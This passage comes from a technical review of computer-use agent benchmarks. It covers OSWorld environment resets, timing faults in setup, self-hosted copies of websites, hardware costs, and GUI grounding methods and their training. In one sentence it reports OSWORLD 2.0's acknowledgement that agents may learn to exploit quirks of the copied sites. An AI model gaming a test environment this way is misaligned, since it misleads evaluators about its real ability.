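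Resetting the virtual machine can trigger the login failures that lead many testers to leave these tasks out. When a login comes from an unfamiliar device, Google may ask for a code sent by phone or refuse the login until the owner resets the password. The maintainers say they have no permanent solution and advise testers not to change devices or IP addresses often. Starting a new AWS machine is the most thorough way to reset the desktop, but it may also be the most likely to trigger Google's checks, because the new machine will often have a new public IP address.

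Network addresses also affect access to ordinary websites. XLANG Lab found that some sites, including NBA.com, blocked OSWorld's machines or were unavailable in certain countries. The team added support for a proxy, a server that passes on the machine's web traffic under a different address, and kept a single address for tasks that require a person to verify the login. OSWorld warns that tasks will fail and scores will drop without the required configuration. Two testers who start from the same snapshot can therefore get different scores if only one has paid for a proxy.

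Dates are another problem, because a task that asks for a booking on a particular day stops working once that day has passed. XLANG Lab allowed longer booking periods and improved how the scoring scripts work out relative dates such as "next Monday". Setting the virtual machine's clock back would not solve the problem, because the booking site would still use today's date. Browsers may also reject a secure site if the clock is too far off, because they check that the site's security certificate is currently valid.

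### When setup commands run too early

OSWorld's replayed setup can go wrong even when the snapshot and the network are fine. One task asks the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to "where my cursor is located" in a document. The harness is supposed to put the cursor on the ninth line by opening the document in LibreOffice Writer and pressing the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart.

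This works only if Writer has finished loading the document and placed the cursor on the first line. Otherwise, some or all of the key presses have no effect, and the cursor might still be on line one when the agent takes over. Nothing on the screen shows that the cursor is in the wrong place. An agent that follows the instruction will then insert the picture on line one, and a check that expects it on line nine will fail the agent for a mistake in the setup.

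Faults like this depend on the machine's speed, so they can look like differences between agents. They became more likely on AWS, where a new machine loads parts of its disk only when a program first needs them. LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time on a new machine, and this delay can recur in every task that uses it if the harness creates a new machine each time. XLANG Lab reduced the delay by shrinking the image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusting the disk's speed settings.

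The team also changed the command that opens files so that it waits for the file to open before the next command runs. Previously, it sent the request and moved on immediately. They adjusted the remaining pauses by trial and error for different types of AWS machine. Waiting for an event is more reliable than waiting for a fixed time, because a pause that is long enough on one machine may be too short on a busier one. But an open file isn't necessarily ready for typing, so a setup script would ideally also check that the cursor had reached line nine.

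Timing remains a problem after the agent takes over. The *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* warns that a screenshot taken too soon after an action may show the screen as it was before. An agent that sees no change may repeat a click that has already worked.

Full snapshots would avoid the fault in the Writer task. Someone could place the cursor on the ninth line, check it and save the running machine, and every agent would start from that state. This is the main argument for accepting the extra gigabytes, and it is strongest for tasks with a complicated desktop and no internet access. It is weaker for tasks that begin with a live web page, because the restored browser would show an old copy of the page and its login might have expired.

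### Making websites resettable

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) deals with the website problem by replacing many live sites with copies that the testers run themselves, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal. The paper reports 31 such sites, but the lists in its appendix have 48 entries. The smaller number may cover only the sites that the released tasks use.

Most of the copies have new names, so Gmail becomes MailHub and Slack becomes TeamChat. This avoids trademark problems and makes it harder to mistake a copy for a phishing site. The new names also help keep the agent on the copies, since it still has access to the open web. If the test's email service were called Gmail, an agent that closed the tab by accident might go to the real Gmail and find none of the messages it needed.

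Each site runs in its own container and stores its data in JSON, the text format OSWorld uses for task configurations. A bank site's data might include the account balance and past payments. Task authors can edit the data on a management page, test the result and save it as the task's starting state.

Before a run, the harness loads this starting state and launches the site. The agent then uses the site through the browser as a person would. If it makes a payment, the site updates its data. When the agent stops, the scoring script reads the final data and any uploaded files. Testers can then reset the site, which they could not do with a real bank. The reset deletes the uploaded files and restores the original data, which removes the payment.

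Several agents can use the same copy of a site at once because the site gives each browser a cookie with a user identifier and keeps each user's data and uploads separate. Two agents can therefore empty the same inbox without affecting each other, which solves the problem OSWorld had with shared Google accounts. However, if an agent cleared all its cookies during a task, the site would probably treat it as a new user without access to the task's data.

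Hosting the sites also lets the testers control what changes during a task. The harness can add an email or chat message while the agent is working, to test whether the agent notices that the situation has changed. On a live service, unplanned messages could also arrive, and they might differ for each agent.

People have to build and maintain the copied sites, and an agent that does well on a simplified copy of a bank's site may still struggle with the real site's pop-ups and security checks. *OSWORLD 2.0* also acknowledges that agents may learn to exploit quirks of the copied sites over time. The agent can still search and browse the open web, so a task that draws on live pages can be only partly reset.

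## What full desktops cost in memory, disk and time

Restoring a clean machine before every task is practical only if the machines need little memory, disk space and time to run. OSWorld's virtual machine comes with 4 GB of memory and four processor cores. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this it uses and compared it with a container they had built to run the same desktop and applications without a virtual machine. Both had the same limits.

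| | OSWorld's virtual machine | Container version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in use | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Disk | 31 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Time to start | 29.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Processor use when idle | 5.7% of one core | 1.4% of one core |

The start time is the median of 20 starts and covers booting, setting up a task and taking the first screenshot. Zhou and colleagues measured memory after each desktop had been idle for about six minutes, and the virtual machine still held nearly all of its 4 GB. An operating system tends to fill spare memory with copies of files it may need again, and the host can't easily distinguish these from memory that a program is using. The container started only eight seconds faster, probably because both versions had to load a desktop and prepare the same task.

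The processor figure matters when many desktops share a host. Each desktop does little while it waits for the model's next action, so several can take turns using the same cores, although they can't take turns using memory in the same way.

Other teams allow more. *OS-Wizard* gives each machine 8 GB of memory and a 64 GB virtual disk. *MintAct* (2026), which also builds on OSWorld, gives each desktop 40 GB of memory, ten times OSWorld's amount, and ten cores. The teams chose these limits, and a desktop may use much less.

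Memory also affects how long a full snapshot takes to restore. *Readie* (2026) timed 50 snapshots of small sandboxes for running code and fitted a straight line:

$$T = 0.32 + 0.0031\,S$$

Here $T$ is the restore time in seconds and $S$ is the size of the saved memory in megabytes. A 500 MB snapshot takes about 1.9 seconds. If the formula held for a desktop with 3,800 MB, the restore would take about 12 seconds, yet *Gym-Anything* reports about three seconds for its virtual machines. The hardware and software differ, so the formula is more useful for showing how restore time grows with memory size than for predicting the time itself.

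Skipping empty memory can save time. *Aquifer* (2026) examined snapshots of the very small virtual machines that cloud providers use to run short programs. The machines had 1.5 GB of memory, and on average 82.8% of their pages contained only zeros. A desktop that has been running for a while will probably have fewer empty pages, so skipping them should save less time.

A restored machine may not reach full speed immediately. *Taming Serverless Cold Starts Through OS Co-Design* (2025) found that when a saved virtual machine resumes, its operating system runs postponed background work, which competes with the user's program. The study used short cloud programs, but a desktop has at least as many background services.

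### From one computer to fifty

When OSWorld ran in VMware on personal computers, parallel runs were possible in theory, but XLANG Lab says VMware used too much of a computer's capacity and evaluations took too long. VMware also became harder to download after Broadcom bought it. With QEMU inside Docker, the team could run 8 or 16 desktops on one server. Sixteen desktops at 4 GB each need 64 GB of memory, which is ordinary for a server but more than most laptops have.

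The move to AWS raised the number to 50. XLANG Lab credits Windows Agent Arena with the idea and says evaluation time fell from more than ten hours to minutes.

Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If each of the 369 tasks takes two minutes, one machine takes 738 minutes, or 12.3 hours, to run them all. An even split across fifty machines would take 14.8 minutes, but a task can't be divided between machines, so some machines run eight tasks and take 16 minutes.

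A person needs roughly two minutes per task, but agents' times vary much more. Bonatti and colleagues assume 10 to 20 steps per task and 10 to 30 seconds per step. At those rates, OSWorld would take 10 to 62 hours on one machine, or 12 to 74 minutes on 50. Spending 30 seconds to start a fresh machine before each task would add about four minutes to the 50-machine run.

LibreOffice could also take a minute to open on a new AWS machine while its files loaded from slower storage (lazy loading). OSWorld has 117 tasks that use only LibreOffice. If each ran on a new machine and lost a minute, the delays would total nearly two hours of machine time but add only two or three minutes to a run on 50 machines. The delay did more harm by disrupting setup commands that needed a document to be open.

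To fix this, XLANG Lab halved the disk image and adjusted the disk's speed settings. It gives no before-and-after times, so the separate effects of the two changes are unknown. Lazy loading fetches blocks only when they are read, so removing files that nobody opens would reduce storage fees but wouldn't necessarily make LibreOffice open sooner. The disk settings may have had more effect on loading time.

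Slow tasks limit how much time extra machines can save. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) reports that some attempts at desktop tasks last more than 40 minutes. Suppose that 368 of OSWorld's tasks take two minutes each and the other takes 40. If the slow task starts last, 50 machines finish after 54 minutes. If it starts first, they finish after 40, and adding machines cannot shorten that. Testers can therefore save time by starting with the tasks they expect to be slow.

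The agent's own software can also account for most of the run time. In Bonatti and colleagues' tests, a parallel run of Windows Agent Arena took a median of 6.5 to 82.2 minutes on the same tasks and desktops, depending on how the agent read the screen and which model it used. The slowest versions used OmniParser, a program that finds text and icons in a screenshot, on machines without graphics processors.

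Most of those experiments used an Azure machine with eight cores and 32 GB of memory, which cost $0.384 an hour in August 2024. At that price, 50 machines would cost $6.40 for 20 minutes, before any fees for the model. One machine running for nearly 17 hours would cost the same. Splitting the evaluation across 50 machines therefore adds little to the rent, only the paid time that the extra machines take to start.

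### Hundreds and thousands of desktops

Testing an agent once takes a few hundred task attempts, but training one can take many thousands. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the scores, so researchers need desktops that run continuously.

In *CUA-Universe* (2026), each desktop had four virtual cores and 4 GB of memory, and an attempt took about five minutes, including the reset. A server with 128 cores can run 32 such desktops without sharing cores, so 10,000 attempts should take about 26 hours, but they took 31 to 36. *CUA-Universe* attributes the difference to resets and to virtual machines that occasionally stalled.

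*OSGym* puts many more desktops on a server by letting them share cores. It limits each desktop to 6 GB of memory and compares three types of rented machine. The last column multiplies the paper's price per desktop by the number of desktops.

| Cores | Memory | Desktops per machine | Cost per desktop per day | Cost per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 192 GB | 36 | $2.10 | $76 |
| 96 | 768 GB | 128 | $0.78 | $100 |
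| 88 | 768 GB | 128 | $0.23 | $29 |

The second machine has four times the memory of the first, costs about a third more, and can run more than three times as many desktops. This supports *OSGym*'s main advice to buy memory before processors. The third machine has no more memory than the second, but its desktops cost less because the machine itself is cheaper. *OSGym*'s headline price of 20 to 30 cents a day therefore depends on finding a similarly cheap machine.

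Both large machines run more desktops than they have cores, which works because the desktops rarely all need the processor at once. *OSGym* found that with one desktop per small server, nearly every server was overloaded at times, and 128 desktops cost about $300 a day. With 64 desktops on each large server, the overload largely disappeared and the cost fell to about $30 a day.

Copy-on-write, which saves *OSGym* most of its disk space, also cut the time to prepare a disk from 30 seconds to 0.8. Running many desktops on one machine can hit other limits, such as the number of open files Linux allows, so *OSGym* raises several of these to prevent silent failures. It also does not start another desktop when less than 10% of the host's memory, or less than 8 GB, is free.

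In its largest published run, *OSGym* used 1,024 desktops to record 2,863 attempts in 121 seconds, and renting the desktops cost $43. The same work would have taken about 32 hours without parallel machines. The 121 seconds exclude setup time. At 20 to 30 cents per desktop per day, $43 pays for 1,024 desktops for three to five hours, so setup or idle time probably accounts for most of the cost.

*OSGym*'s attempts are also surprisingly fast, averaging 2.7 seconds of desktop time per step over nearly 43,000 steps. *cua-speedrun* reports that standard systems take two to three seconds just to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. This leaves very little time for the model to choose an action, so *OSGym*'s rate is a poor basis for planning a slower model's evaluation.

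Several companies and research groups run larger fleets, but they publish less about the resources these use. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports more than 2,000 virtual machines running at once across Linux, Windows and macOS. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several thousand Ubuntu desktops on a cluster of servers. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar number of machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android, with a system that reclaims machines from sessions that exceed their time limit. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of sessions a day.

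The largest figure comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which reports access to nearly 100,000 virtual cores on Alibaba's cloud and claims capacity for tens of thousands of environments. At four cores per desktop, that many cores could run about 25,000 desktops, so the claim is plausible. It covers only capacity and doesn't include how many desktops were in use at a given time.

Starting a fleet of machines is harder than keeping it running, because machines that boot together all read from disk and use the processor heavily at once. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) found that this load could destabilise the virtual machine software, so its system leaves a delay between boots and caps the number of machines on each host.

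Slow attempts also matter less in training than in testing, because a training system can learn from finished attempts while the slow ones continue. *Mage-VL-Cowork* handles its 40-minute attempts this way. A benchmark has to wait for every task or count the unfinished ones as failures.

### Using memory to save time

Testers can avoid waiting for a desktop to boot by starting machines in advance. *OSGym* starts a pool of 128 desktops on each host before training begins. When a task ends, it resets the task's desktop and returns it to the pool.

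In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), preparing the environments took 5 to 10 minutes at each training step, while expensive graphics processors sat idle. Preparing them in advance, along with other changes such as scoring each attempt as soon as it finished, made training three to five times faster.

Keeping 128 desktops idle between tasks, at 3.8 GB each, takes about 486 GB of memory. This makes sense if the next task is seconds away, but it's wasteful for a researcher who runs one evaluation a week.

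Evaluators can also choose how much to prepare on each machine in advance. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests separate pools at different stages of readiness, from a bare system to one with the project's files and software already loaded. The paper deals with coding agents, but a desktop benchmark could similarly keep some machines with LibreOffice open and others with Chrome open. More detailed preparation saves more time on a matching task but makes the machine usable for fewer tasks.

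A pool of desktops needs less memory when the machines share it. *TClone* measured the saving with 16 copies of a live desktop on an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory. The copies used about 9 GB in total and took about 10 seconds to create. CRIU, an existing tool that saves and restores running programs, needed about 14 GB and more than 50 seconds. Sixteen of OSWorld's virtual machines would need about 61 GB and wouldn't fit on that PC. However, the copies use more memory as they diverge, and *TClone* relies on a modified Linux kernel.

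*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several environments share the same running programs. Each environment has its own files, browser profile and settings, and the system directs every action to the right set. A reset replaces this private data and leaves the shared programs running. With eight environments at once, Yan and colleagues report up to 6.2 times as many attempts in a given time and up to 9.2 times less memory per environment.

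Those are the best results across three benchmarks, two of which consist of websites. The savings on OSWorld may be smaller, because a web server can serve many users from one running program, while most desktop programs are designed for a single user. Sharing also weakens the guarantee of a clean start. If the system fails to isolate even one setting that a program keeps in shared memory, one agent's change could affect another agent's task, which separate virtual machines would prevent.

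### How the host can change the score

A slow host can lower an agent's score as well as lengthen the run, even though the step budget counts turns rather than time. Suppose the harness waits two seconds after each click before it takes a screenshot. On a quiet host, a menu opens in one second and the agent sees it. On a crowded host, the menu takes three seconds, so the agent sees the old screen and clicks again, which closes the menu. The agent has now used two steps and made no progress. Those lost steps matter more with a budget of 15 than with 100.

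Lai and colleagues found that OSWorld's virtual machines slowed down and froze when many ran at once, and that some lost their network connections. If a machine freezes before the scoring script has fetched the agent's file, the harness may mark correct work as a failure.

*OSGym* retries a failed action up to ten times by default and moves the task to another machine if the first one doesn't recover. But if a click went through and only its confirmation was lost, a retry could click again.

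XLANG Lab says evaluation results had come to correlate with the machine's performance, which it calls "seemingly absurd", but it doesn't publish a measurement. Two later experiments show how much scores can vary when researchers change the system underneath an agent, though neither experiment changes only the machine's speed.

Zhou and colleagues ran 13 models on 332 OSWorld tasks, once in the original virtual machine and once in their lighter container. Each model's two scores differed by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 5.0 at most, and the models ranked in almost the same order in both. GPT-5.5 scored 72.3% in the virtual machine and 67.9% in the container. The three models that did better in the container were all among the weakest five.

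Some of this may be chance. Zhou and colleagues also ran many of the same models on the original virtual machine in a separate set of experiments, where EvoCUA-8B scored 35.6%, compared with 42.8% in the first set. That 7.2-point gap is larger than any they found between the virtual machine and the container. The settings may have differed between the two sets, so chance may not explain the whole gap, but it does show that a difference of a few points needs repeated runs before it can be attributed to the host.

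Yan and colleagues found larger differences when they tested four models on OSWorld with the usual Docker setup and with their shared system, keeping the prompts, step limit and scoring scripts the same. Every model scored higher on the shared system. Three gained about three points, and the fourth, Muse-Glimmer-30B, went from 24.4% to 34.4%. Speed could be one reason, but the two systems also store and restore data differently. Comparing scores from different setups is risky, since one model gained ten points here without being changed.

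A cleaner experiment would use one disk image and one model, run each task many times, and change only the number of desktops on the host. Until someone publishes such results, testers can at least report the host's processor and memory, how many desktops shared it, and whether hardware acceleration was on. Virtual machines on Linux normally get this acceleration from KVM, which runs most of their code directly on the host's processor. Where KVM is missing, as it often is on shared servers, the system in the *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* automatically switches to much slower software emulation, and a tester who doesn't check could wrongly conclude that the agent is weaker.

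*cua-speedrun*, which measures how quickly agents finish, avoids the problem by running every environment on the same hosted service. XLANG Lab does something similar for OSWorld's verified leaderboard by running each submitted agent itself.

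## How a model turns an instruction into a point on the screen

An agent can't make progress if its clicks miss, even on a fast, freshly reset machine. For each click, the agent decides which element to use and then finds where it is. The second step, GUI grounding, turns a description such as "the last thumbnail on the left" into a pair of coordinates. In the slide task, an agent might correctly decide to select the last thumbnail but mistakenly click the one above it.

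A language model decides what to click mostly from knowledge of how software works, which it picks up from manuals, forum posts and code. It must then locate that element in an image, often to within a few pixels, and reading text gives it little practice at this step, called grounding. In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) called grounding a key challenge after GPT-4V, a leading general model at the time, hit the right element in fewer than one in five attempts.

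Models of that period had learned to locate objects in photographs. *GoClick* (2026) notes that interface elements fill much less of the image than objects in standard photo datasets, and that many look alike. Early models also worked with small images. SeeClick's input was 448 × 448 pixels, so a 24-pixel icon on a 1920-pixel-wide screen shrank to less than six pixels wide.

Another difficulty is that vision models divide an image into square patches, often 28 or 32 pixels wide in recent models, and compute one set of features for each. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a mismatch between these coarse patches and coordinates, which can specify any pixel.

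Researchers have tried several ways around these problems:

| Method | Model's input | Model's output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | Screenshot and instruction | Two numbers | The click lands just off a small target |
| Accessibility tree | Text list of elements and positions | An element or its position | The list omits or misplaces the target |
| Set-of-Mark | Screenshot with numbered boxes | A number | The target has no box |
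| Separate grounding model | Screenshot and a planner's description | Coordinates | The description fits several elements |
| Patch selection | Screenshot and instruction | A score for each patch | The patch is right but the point within it is wrong |
| Zooming | Screenshot, then an enlarged crop | A point in the crop | The crop leaves out the target |

Many systems combine these. A separate grounding model can write coordinates or select patches, for example, and either kind can zoom.

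### Coordinates written as text

In the simplest method, the model writes the position as text. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to view a musician's new album on a phone, and the correct answer is "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across and 40% of the way down. Earlier systems had added 1,000 special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each step across the screen. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary digits, so they didn't have to change the vocabulary.

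A weakness of writing coordinates as text is that standard training compares the model's output with the correct text one token at a time and doesn't directly measure how far the predicted point is from the target. Suppose the correct value is 0.49 and the model writes one digit per token. An answer of 0.50 has two wrong digits but lands almost in the right place, while 0.99 has only one wrong digit but lands at the far edge of the screen. A model can still learn which numbers are close together, but it needs many examples.

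Commercial models still return coordinates. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* page, Claude gives positions as pixel coordinates in the screenshot it received. Google's documentation for Gemini describes normalised coordinates, which don't depend on the screen's size.

### From the model's image to the real screen

Harnesses often shrink a screenshot before sending it, to save tokens or meet a size limit. If the model's image is $W_m$ pixels wide and $H_m$ high, and the real screen is $W_s$ by $H_s$, the harness converts the model's point $(x_m, y_m)$ like this:

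$$x_s = x_m \times \frac{W_s}{W_m}, \qquad y_s = y_m \times \frac{H_s}{H_m}$$

The conversion enlarges the model's errors too. If the harness reduces a 3840 × 2160 screenshot to 1280 × 720, both dimensions shrink by a factor of three, and a 24-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide. If the model's answer is 5 pixels to the right of the icon's centre in the reduced image, the real click lands 15 pixels to the right. The icon extends only 12 pixels from its centre on the real screen, so the click misses by 3 pixels.

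The same 5-pixel error would be harmless in a larger image:

| Size of the model's image | Icon's width in that image | Error on the real screen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720 | 8 pixels | 15 pixels | Miss |
| 1920 × 1080 | 12 pixels | 10 pixels | Hit |
| 2576 × 1449 | 16 pixels | 7.5 pixels | Hit |
| 3840 × 2160 | 24 pixels | 5 pixels | Hit |

A model's error may grow with image size, so larger images may help less than the table suggests. They also require more processing. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide recommends sending the full screenshot, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this improves click accuracy. A 3840 × 2160 screenshot has 8.3 million pixels, which is within that limit. Anthropic's newer models accept images up to 2576 pixels on the long edge, but the page for its computer-use tool still advises against going above 1920 × 1080.

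Mistakes in the conversion can move a click by much more than 5 pixels. A button at (3000, 1500) on the real screen appears at (1000, 500) in the 1280 × 720 image. If the harness doesn't multiply by three, it clicks at (1000, 500), far above and to the left of the button. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes a less obvious version of this mistake. With the older tool, the API shrank oversized screenshots without warning, so the model worked from a smaller image than the harness had sent. The newer tool rejects them instead. Macs with Retina displays can cause a similar fault, because their screenshots have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system that controls the mouse.

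Faults like these push clicks in a consistent direction, so a developer can usually spot them by drawing the clicks on the screenshots.

### Accessibility trees and Set-of-Mark

With an accessibility tree, the model doesn't have to measure positions on the screen. Suppose the tree lists a "Save" button 24 pixels square, with its top left corner at (412, 88). The agent adds half the width and half the height to those coordinates and clicks at (424, 100), which is the exact center of the button if the entry is correct.

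The entry may be wrong or missing. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of a million home pages in which 95.9% had accessibility errors, with an average of 56.8 per page. The survey covered websites, so it is only a rough guide to how complete desktop labels are. Positions can also be out of date. In *GTA1*, Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025) found recorded boxes that didn't line up with the picture, which they attribute to animations and rendering delays.

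Set-of-Mark, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the model use the picture without having to give coordinates:

1. The harness collects a box for each element, from the accessibility tree, a web page's code or a detection program such as OmniParser.
2. It draws the boxes on the screenshot and gives each one a number.
3. The model looks at the marked screenshot and answers with a number, such as 17.
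4. The harness looks up box 17 and clicks its centre.

Numbered boxes suit a model that can recognise a "Save" icon and read the number next to it but can't give its exact position. However, the model can choose only from the boxes it receives, so it can't select an icon that has no box, a spot in the middle of a photograph or a gap between two letters. On a crowded screen, the labels can also cover the icons the model needs to recognise.

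Gou and colleagues argued that agents should instead work from plain screenshots, as people do. They also pointed out that collecting the extra information takes time at every step. The tools from Anthropic and OpenAI now work from plain screenshots. Anthropic also tried drawing a grid of coordinates over the screenshot to help the model measure, but found no reliable improvement.

### A separate grounding model

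A system can also give the two parts of the job to different models. In Gou and colleagues' design, a general model, the planner, takes the task and the screenshot and writes a description such as "the heart button under the Pokémon shirt". Their grounding model, UGround, takes that description and the same screenshot and returns the coordinates.

The planner can then be any strong general model, even one that can't click accurately. Savarese and colleagues have the planner propose several actions at each step and a judge model pick the best. Only actions that need a screen position go to the grounding model, so key presses skip it.

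The planner's description of the target is the most likely source of error. If the description is "the close button" and three windows are open, the grounding model must pick one, often without receiving the overall task. Savarese and colleagues found that having the grounding model reason in words before answering made it less accurate on still screenshots. In live runs, reasoning could help if the model also received the task and the earlier steps, which suggests that the extra context made the reasoning useful.

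A planner's instruction may also refer to something that isn't on the screen. A grounding model should then refuse, but most return a point anyway. For *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) made more than 2.6 million refusal examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, yet the models they trained rarely refused. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) instructs its model to output a click at (0, 0) when the target is absent. The harness must treat this as a refusal, or it will click the top left corner of the screen.

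UI-TARS, Claude and OpenAI's computer-use models each handle both planning and grounding, so they don't need to pass a description to a second model. The two abilities can still differ. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was better at reasoning. The gap in clicking precision narrowed with Opus 4.7, which also accepts larger images.

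### Selecting patches of the image

*GUI-Actor* does without written coordinates. Where the numbers would go, the model produces a special token whose internal representation summarises what it is looking for. The system compares this with the features of every patch in the screenshot:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(z \cdot z_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $z$ is a vector (a list of numbers) computed from the special token, $z_i$ is the vector for patch $i$, $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and $M$ is the number of patches. The more closely a patch matches the token, the higher its score $a_i$. The scores sum to 1 and form a map of where the target is likely to be.

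The map also provides other candidate points without extra computation, and a second, smaller model can check them. This checker receives the screenshot with a red circle at a candidate point and predicts whether the point fits the instruction. *GUI-Actor* considers up to 20 candidates, starting with the highest-scoring, and accepts the first one that the checker rates as a fit with high confidence.

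A system that picks the right patch and clicks its centre can still miss the target. Suppose patches are 32 pixels wide and a 24-pixel-wide icon begins 20 pixels into one of them. The icon overlaps two patches, but the centre of each lies 4 pixels outside the icon, so clicking either centre misses.

*GUI-AIMA* (2025) reduces this problem by giving more weight in training to patches near the target's centre. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) predicts a mask of all the pixels where a click would work, then calculates a point from it with a fixed rule. *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first selects a patch, then uses a small additional component to choose a pixel inside it.

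Even then, the training has to match the way the system makes its final choice. Tian and colleagues give the example of ten correct pixels with 9% probability each and one wrong pixel with 10%. The model puts 90% of the probability on the target, but a system that takes the single most likely pixel will miss. They therefore train the best target pixels to outrank every pixel outside the target.

Selecting a location directly is also faster than writing numbers one token at a time. In Tian and colleagues' tests, their more thoroughly trained 4-billion-parameter model took 0.32 seconds per target, while GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, which writes coordinates, took about a second.

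### Zooming in for a second look

If an icon is too small in the reduced screenshot, the harness can crop the relevant part of the original and enlarge it. *GUI-Lens* (2026) does this in several steps, using general models not trained specifically for grounding. It then converts the click in the last crop back to a position on the full screen.

In the earlier example, suppose the harness cuts out a region of 960 × 540 pixels and enlarges it to 1280 × 720. The icon is now 32 pixels wide in the model's image, and a 5-pixel error comes to only 3.75 pixels on the real screen. If the region's left edge is at 2880 and the model answers $x = 640$, the click goes to

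$$x_s = 2880 + 640 \times \frac{960}{1280} = 3360$$

The main risk is that the first guess is wrong and the crop doesn't contain the target, in which case a sharper view won't help. A close-up can also hide which window or panel a button belongs to.

Tian and colleagues address both problems with a search model that they use for training. It divides the screenshot into a 4 × 4 grid and keeps the two most promising cells. It then divides an enlarged crop of each cell into an 8 × 8 grid, keeps the two best results and repeats the process. With every crop, the model also receives an overview of the whole screen and predicts whether the target is visible. Each search takes three runs of the language model, so they train a second model to imitate the results in a single pass.

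Anthropic lets Claude zoom in on a region of the screen as one of its actions, and the harness returns that region at full resolution. Cutting every screenshot into tiles didn't improve accuracy in the company's tests, perhaps because tiling removes the surrounding context even when a closer look is unnecessary.

Better resolution can't fix every miss. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 160,000 predictions from ten grounding models and checked where the wrong clicks landed. Depending on the dataset, an average of 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element instead of the background, much more often than random clicks would have. Most of those elements were also far from the target relative to its size. Some of these clicks may be measurement errors that happened to land on something else, but the pattern suggests that models choose the wrong element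 more often than they narrowly miss the right one. This matters to users because clicking "Pay now" instead of "Review details" can cost money, while clicking the background usually does nothing.

### How grounding models learn

The basic training example is a screenshot, a description of one element and the box around that element. These examples are easy to collect from web pages because the code often describes each element and a browser can calculate where it appears. Cheng and colleagues took about 300,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their descriptions were visible text and the titles that appear when someone hovers over an element.

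Planners describe elements in more varied ways. They might call the same button "the red icon labelled UNIQLO", "the button at the top left" or "the way back to the homepage". Gou and colleagues combined rules with language models to describe elements by appearance, position and function. Their training set covers 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots, and about 90% of the elements come from web pages they processed automatically.

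Web pages contain few of the controls that desktop programs use, so Xie, Deng and colleagues built many synthetic interfaces. They extracted icons from software files and had a language model adapt the code of standard components, for example to turn a plain slider into a temperature control. Because their software drew each interface, it could record the exact position of every part. They added design templates and real screenshots to cover whole layouts. The resulting dataset, Jedi, has 4 million examples.

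To filter out errors in automatic labels, Savarese and colleagues compare each recorded box with the boxes that OmniParser finds in the screenshot. They discard an example if its best match has an intersection over union (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) below 0.3. This threshold is lenient, since a square box shifted sideways by half its width still scores 0.33. A box drawn around the wrong button also passes, because the test accepts a match with any element.

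Ordinary supervised training commonly teaches the model to reproduce the centre of the box. On a button 200 pixels wide, a click 80 pixels from the centre works perfectly well, but the training treats it as a mistake. Reinforcement learning can instead reward any point $(x, y)$ inside the box:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \text{ and } y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

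Savarese and colleagues have the model produce several answers to the same instruction. They subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of eight answers hit the box, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each hit gets a weight of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58, so training makes answers like the two hits more likely. If all eight hit or all eight miss, the model learns nothing from that example.

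This reward gives a near miss the same score as a distant one, and it gives no credit for clicking a different element that does the same thing. In an online shop, a product's picture and its name may open the same page, but the target box surrounds only one of them. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, rewarded such equivalent clicks when training models with 3 billion parameters. They found no consistent improvement across three training runs and four test sets. The narrower reward therefore seems adequate for training, at least for models of that size, even though it sometimes marks a useful click as wrong.

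Zhang and colleagues collected 4,292 cases in which a grounding model had clicked a plausible but wrong element, and trained a new model to score the correct element above the wrong one. Training on these cases and an equal number of ordinary examples raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 70.2% on OSWorld-G, a set of still screenshots that Xie, Deng and colleagues took from OSWorld runs. The gain fits with their finding that many errors come from confusing one element with another.

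### Dragging, selecting text and moving sliders

A drag needs a start point and an end point, and an error in either can spoil it. If a model gets each point right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 81% of the time. The model also has to recognise that it should drag. Liao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clicking*, found that existing models, including OpenAI's computer-use agent, tended strongly to click when the instruction called for a drag.

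Selecting text is especially hard because a selection starts and ends between characters. A web page's code usually gives a box for a whole paragraph but none for a sentence inside it. Liao and colleagues therefore used text recognition to find the box around each word and had a language model choose the words where the selection should start and end. This gave them 161,000 training examples.

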